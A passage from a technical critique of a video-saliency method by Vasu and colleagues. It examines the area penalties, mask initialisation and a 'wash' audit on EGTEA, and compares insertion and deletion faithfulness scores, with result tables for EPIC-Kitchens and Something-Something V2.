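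They argue that a symmetric penalty makes the mask fill its budget exactly, and prove that the area differs from the budget by at most

L√N/(2λ),

where N is the number of mask values, λ the weight of the penalty and L a limit on the gradient of the prediction loss. This only forces the two together if λ is very large. A clip has N = 401,408 mask values at full resolution. With λ = 0.384, the weight they use for their own area penalty on EGTEA, the limit is 825 × L. The appearance gradient they measured there averaged 0.0145, which would already put the limit at about 12, although two shares of a clip can never differ by more than 1.

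An oversized mask also hurts the deletion score. Suppose all the evidence lies in 10% of the pixels, and the classifier's score falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the test removes them. A mask that ranks exactly these pixels first gets a deletion AUC of ½ × 0.10 = 0.05. A mask that marks 66% of the pixels, including the evidence, but ranks them in random order gets ½ × 0.66 = 0.33. STEP's values are nearly all 0 or 1, so a single large mask gives little information about how to rank the pixels inside it. This is why Li and colleagues added up masks for four budgets before scoring them. Vasu and colleagues do not mention this step, and if they skipped it, STEP's deletion score is probably worse than it needs to be.

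### Why the masks are so small

Vasu and colleagues attribute the small masks to the one-sided penalty and say that the appearance masks settle at about a fifth of the budget on both kitchen datasets. That is roughly true on EGTEA, where the masks cover 12.4% with a budget of 53%. But on EPIC-Kitchens they cover 10.3%, which is about half the budget of 20%.

The one-sided penalty does not push a mask below its budget. It only allows a mask that is already smaller to stay that way, and the proof in the paper establishes no more than this. The starting values are another likely cause. Each mask value is

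1/(1 + e^(−τz)),

where the optimiser adjusts z and the program raises τ from 1 to 10 during the 500 steps. Every z starts at −1, which gives a value of 0.27. If nothing changes z, the value falls to 0.00005 by the end. A pixel thus ends up hidden unless something actively makes it visible. Starting with a fully visible clip would show how much of the small size comes from this choice.

The percentages also understate how much sharp content the classifier receives. On EPIC-Kitchens, the appearance mask covers 10.3% of the clip and the motion mask keeps 24.5% of the frames. If all the visible pixels lie in kept frames, they cover about 10.3/24.5 = 42% of each one. The replaced frames are copies of kept frames, so about 42% of every frame in the altered clip is sharp, not 10.3%. The mask still selects little distinct content, which helps when a person has to inspect it.

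On Something-Something V2, the appearance mask covers 22.8% of the clip, but the motion mask keeps 22.1% of the frames. Even if the appearance mask covered every pixel of the kept frames, some of it must lie on replaced frames, where it has no effect. In the *pour water* clip, for example, the appearance mask marks three frames, and the motion mask keeps only two of them.

### The *wash* audit

Vasu and colleagues suggest using the motion masks to look for classes that a network recognises without movement. They grouped 200 EGTEA clips by predicted verb and looked for verbs with few kept frames and high confidence:

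| Verb | Clips | Average frames kept, of 8 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 5 | 0.8 | 0.895 |
| Cut | 10 | 1.4 | 0.849 |
| Move around | 4 | 1.5 | 0.776 |
| Close | 3 | 1.67 | 0.875 |

These figures fit the earlier suggestion that the classifier recognises *wash* from a sink or running water. However, an average of 0.8 kept frames across five clips means four kept frames in total, so the motion mask keeps no frame in at least one clip. This is a problem because that clip has no "nearest kept frame" to copy.

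Under the printed formula, an empty motion mask keeps most of the clip's movement instead of freezing it. If all the motion values are about equally low, the weights depend only on distance, and each frame becomes a copy of a direct neighbour. Frames 1 to 8, for example, might become 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The optimisation also starts from an empty motion mask, because the starting value of 0.27 is below 0.5. If the classifier is already confident at that point, selecting frames can improve the objective only slightly, and the mask may stay empty whether or not the classifier uses movement.

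A mask that keeps exactly one frame is better evidence, because the classifier then receives a still picture. But the classifier's confidence has to be measured on the altered clip, and the paper doesn't state whether its averages are for the altered or original clips. The still-frame test that Vasu and colleagues propose would settle the question with one run of the classifier per clip.

### Insertion or deletion?

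The two-mask method does better on deletion than on insertion, so its ranking depends on which metric is trusted more. On EPIC-Kitchens with TSM, its appearance insertion score is 0.44, against 0.57 for STEP and 0.59 for the single mask. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes insertion as a test of whether restoring the selected features reproduces the original response. By that test, the lower score is a weakness. Vasu and colleagues argue instead that insertion favours large masks, and they use deletion as their main measure.

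Their argument compares two masks that rank the pixels in the same order, one of which contains the other. They assume that each mask is "faithful", which means, among other things, that pixels outside it add nothing to the score until the test has restored the whole clip. If the extra pixels in the larger mask raise the score at a rate of at least σ, and the masks cover shares a₁ and a₂ of the clip, the larger mask's insertion AUC is higher by at least

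½ × σ × (a₂ − a₁)².

These assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the smaller mask covers 10% of the clip and brings the score to 0.6, and the larger one covers 20% and brings it to 0.8. The insertion test for the smaller mask also restores the larger mask's extra pixels before the end. If those pixels can raise the score to 0.8, they should normally do so here too, but the definition of a faithful mask requires the score to stay at 0.6. If the extra pixels contain evidence, the smaller mask missed it and the larger mask's higher score is justified.

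For deletion, Vasu and colleagues assume that the smaller mask covers all the evidence. Removing the pixels it covers lowers the score to that of a fully blurred clip, and removing more changes nothing, so both masks get the same deletion AUC. But if the extra pixels contain no evidence, the insertion scores should be equal as well. The contrast between the metrics comes largely from assuming that the extra pixels are informative in the insertion proof and useless in the deletion proof. Both proofs also need masks that rank the pixels in the same order, which separately optimised masks don't do.

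An experiment with artificial masks gives more direct evidence. Vasu and colleagues took a fixed share of each mask, its "precision", from the top of a gradient map and chose the rest at random. They then enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the clip:

| Precision | Insertion, 5% mask | Insertion, 60% mask | Deletion, 5% mask | Deletion, 60% mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
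| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

Both metrics improved as the masks grew, but insertion depended more on size, especially at high precision. The higher insertion scores may still be justified, because the large mask probably contains more real evidence. At a precision of 0.9, the part taken from the gradient map covers 4.5% of the clip in the small mask and 54% in the large one.

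In 2021, Li and colleagues rejected deletion as unreliable because of adversarial effects. Their warning may not apply fully to the 2026 comparison, because they tested Grad-CAM and gradient maps and replaced the removed pieces with the average of the training data. Vasu and colleagues score smooth masks and use blur instead, which should cause fewer adversarial effects. They don't report deletion scores for random masks or Li and colleagues' reliability measure, either of which would have shown whether the problem remains.

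Their own tests give a stronger reason not to rely on deletion alone. On 20 clips from Something-Something V2, they stopped the optimisation after different numbers of steps:

| Steps | Appearance insertion | Motion insertion | Appearance deletion | Motion deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 250 | 0.226 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| 500 | 0.281 | 0.395 | 0.134 | 0.209 |
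| 750 | 0.292 | 0.448 | 0.143 | 0.237 |

The masks had their best deletion scores after 100 steps and became worse the longer the optimiser ran. Yet after 100 steps, the selected pixels preserved the prediction in only 55% of clips, compared with 97% after 500. The motion test starts from a clip that already has the appearance mask applied, so a poor appearance mask lowers the class score before the test removes any frames. Very small values of λ_D similarly produced masks that had low deletion scores, 0.018 and 0.026, but preserved almost nothing. Vasu and colleagues conclude from the λ_D results that a low deletion AUC alone is not evidence of a good explanation. Their kitchen results are more convincing because the selected pixels and frames also preserve the prediction in at least 97% of clips with TSM. The Something-Something V2 motion masks have the same low deletion score as the appearance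 masks, 0.11, but fail the preservation test.
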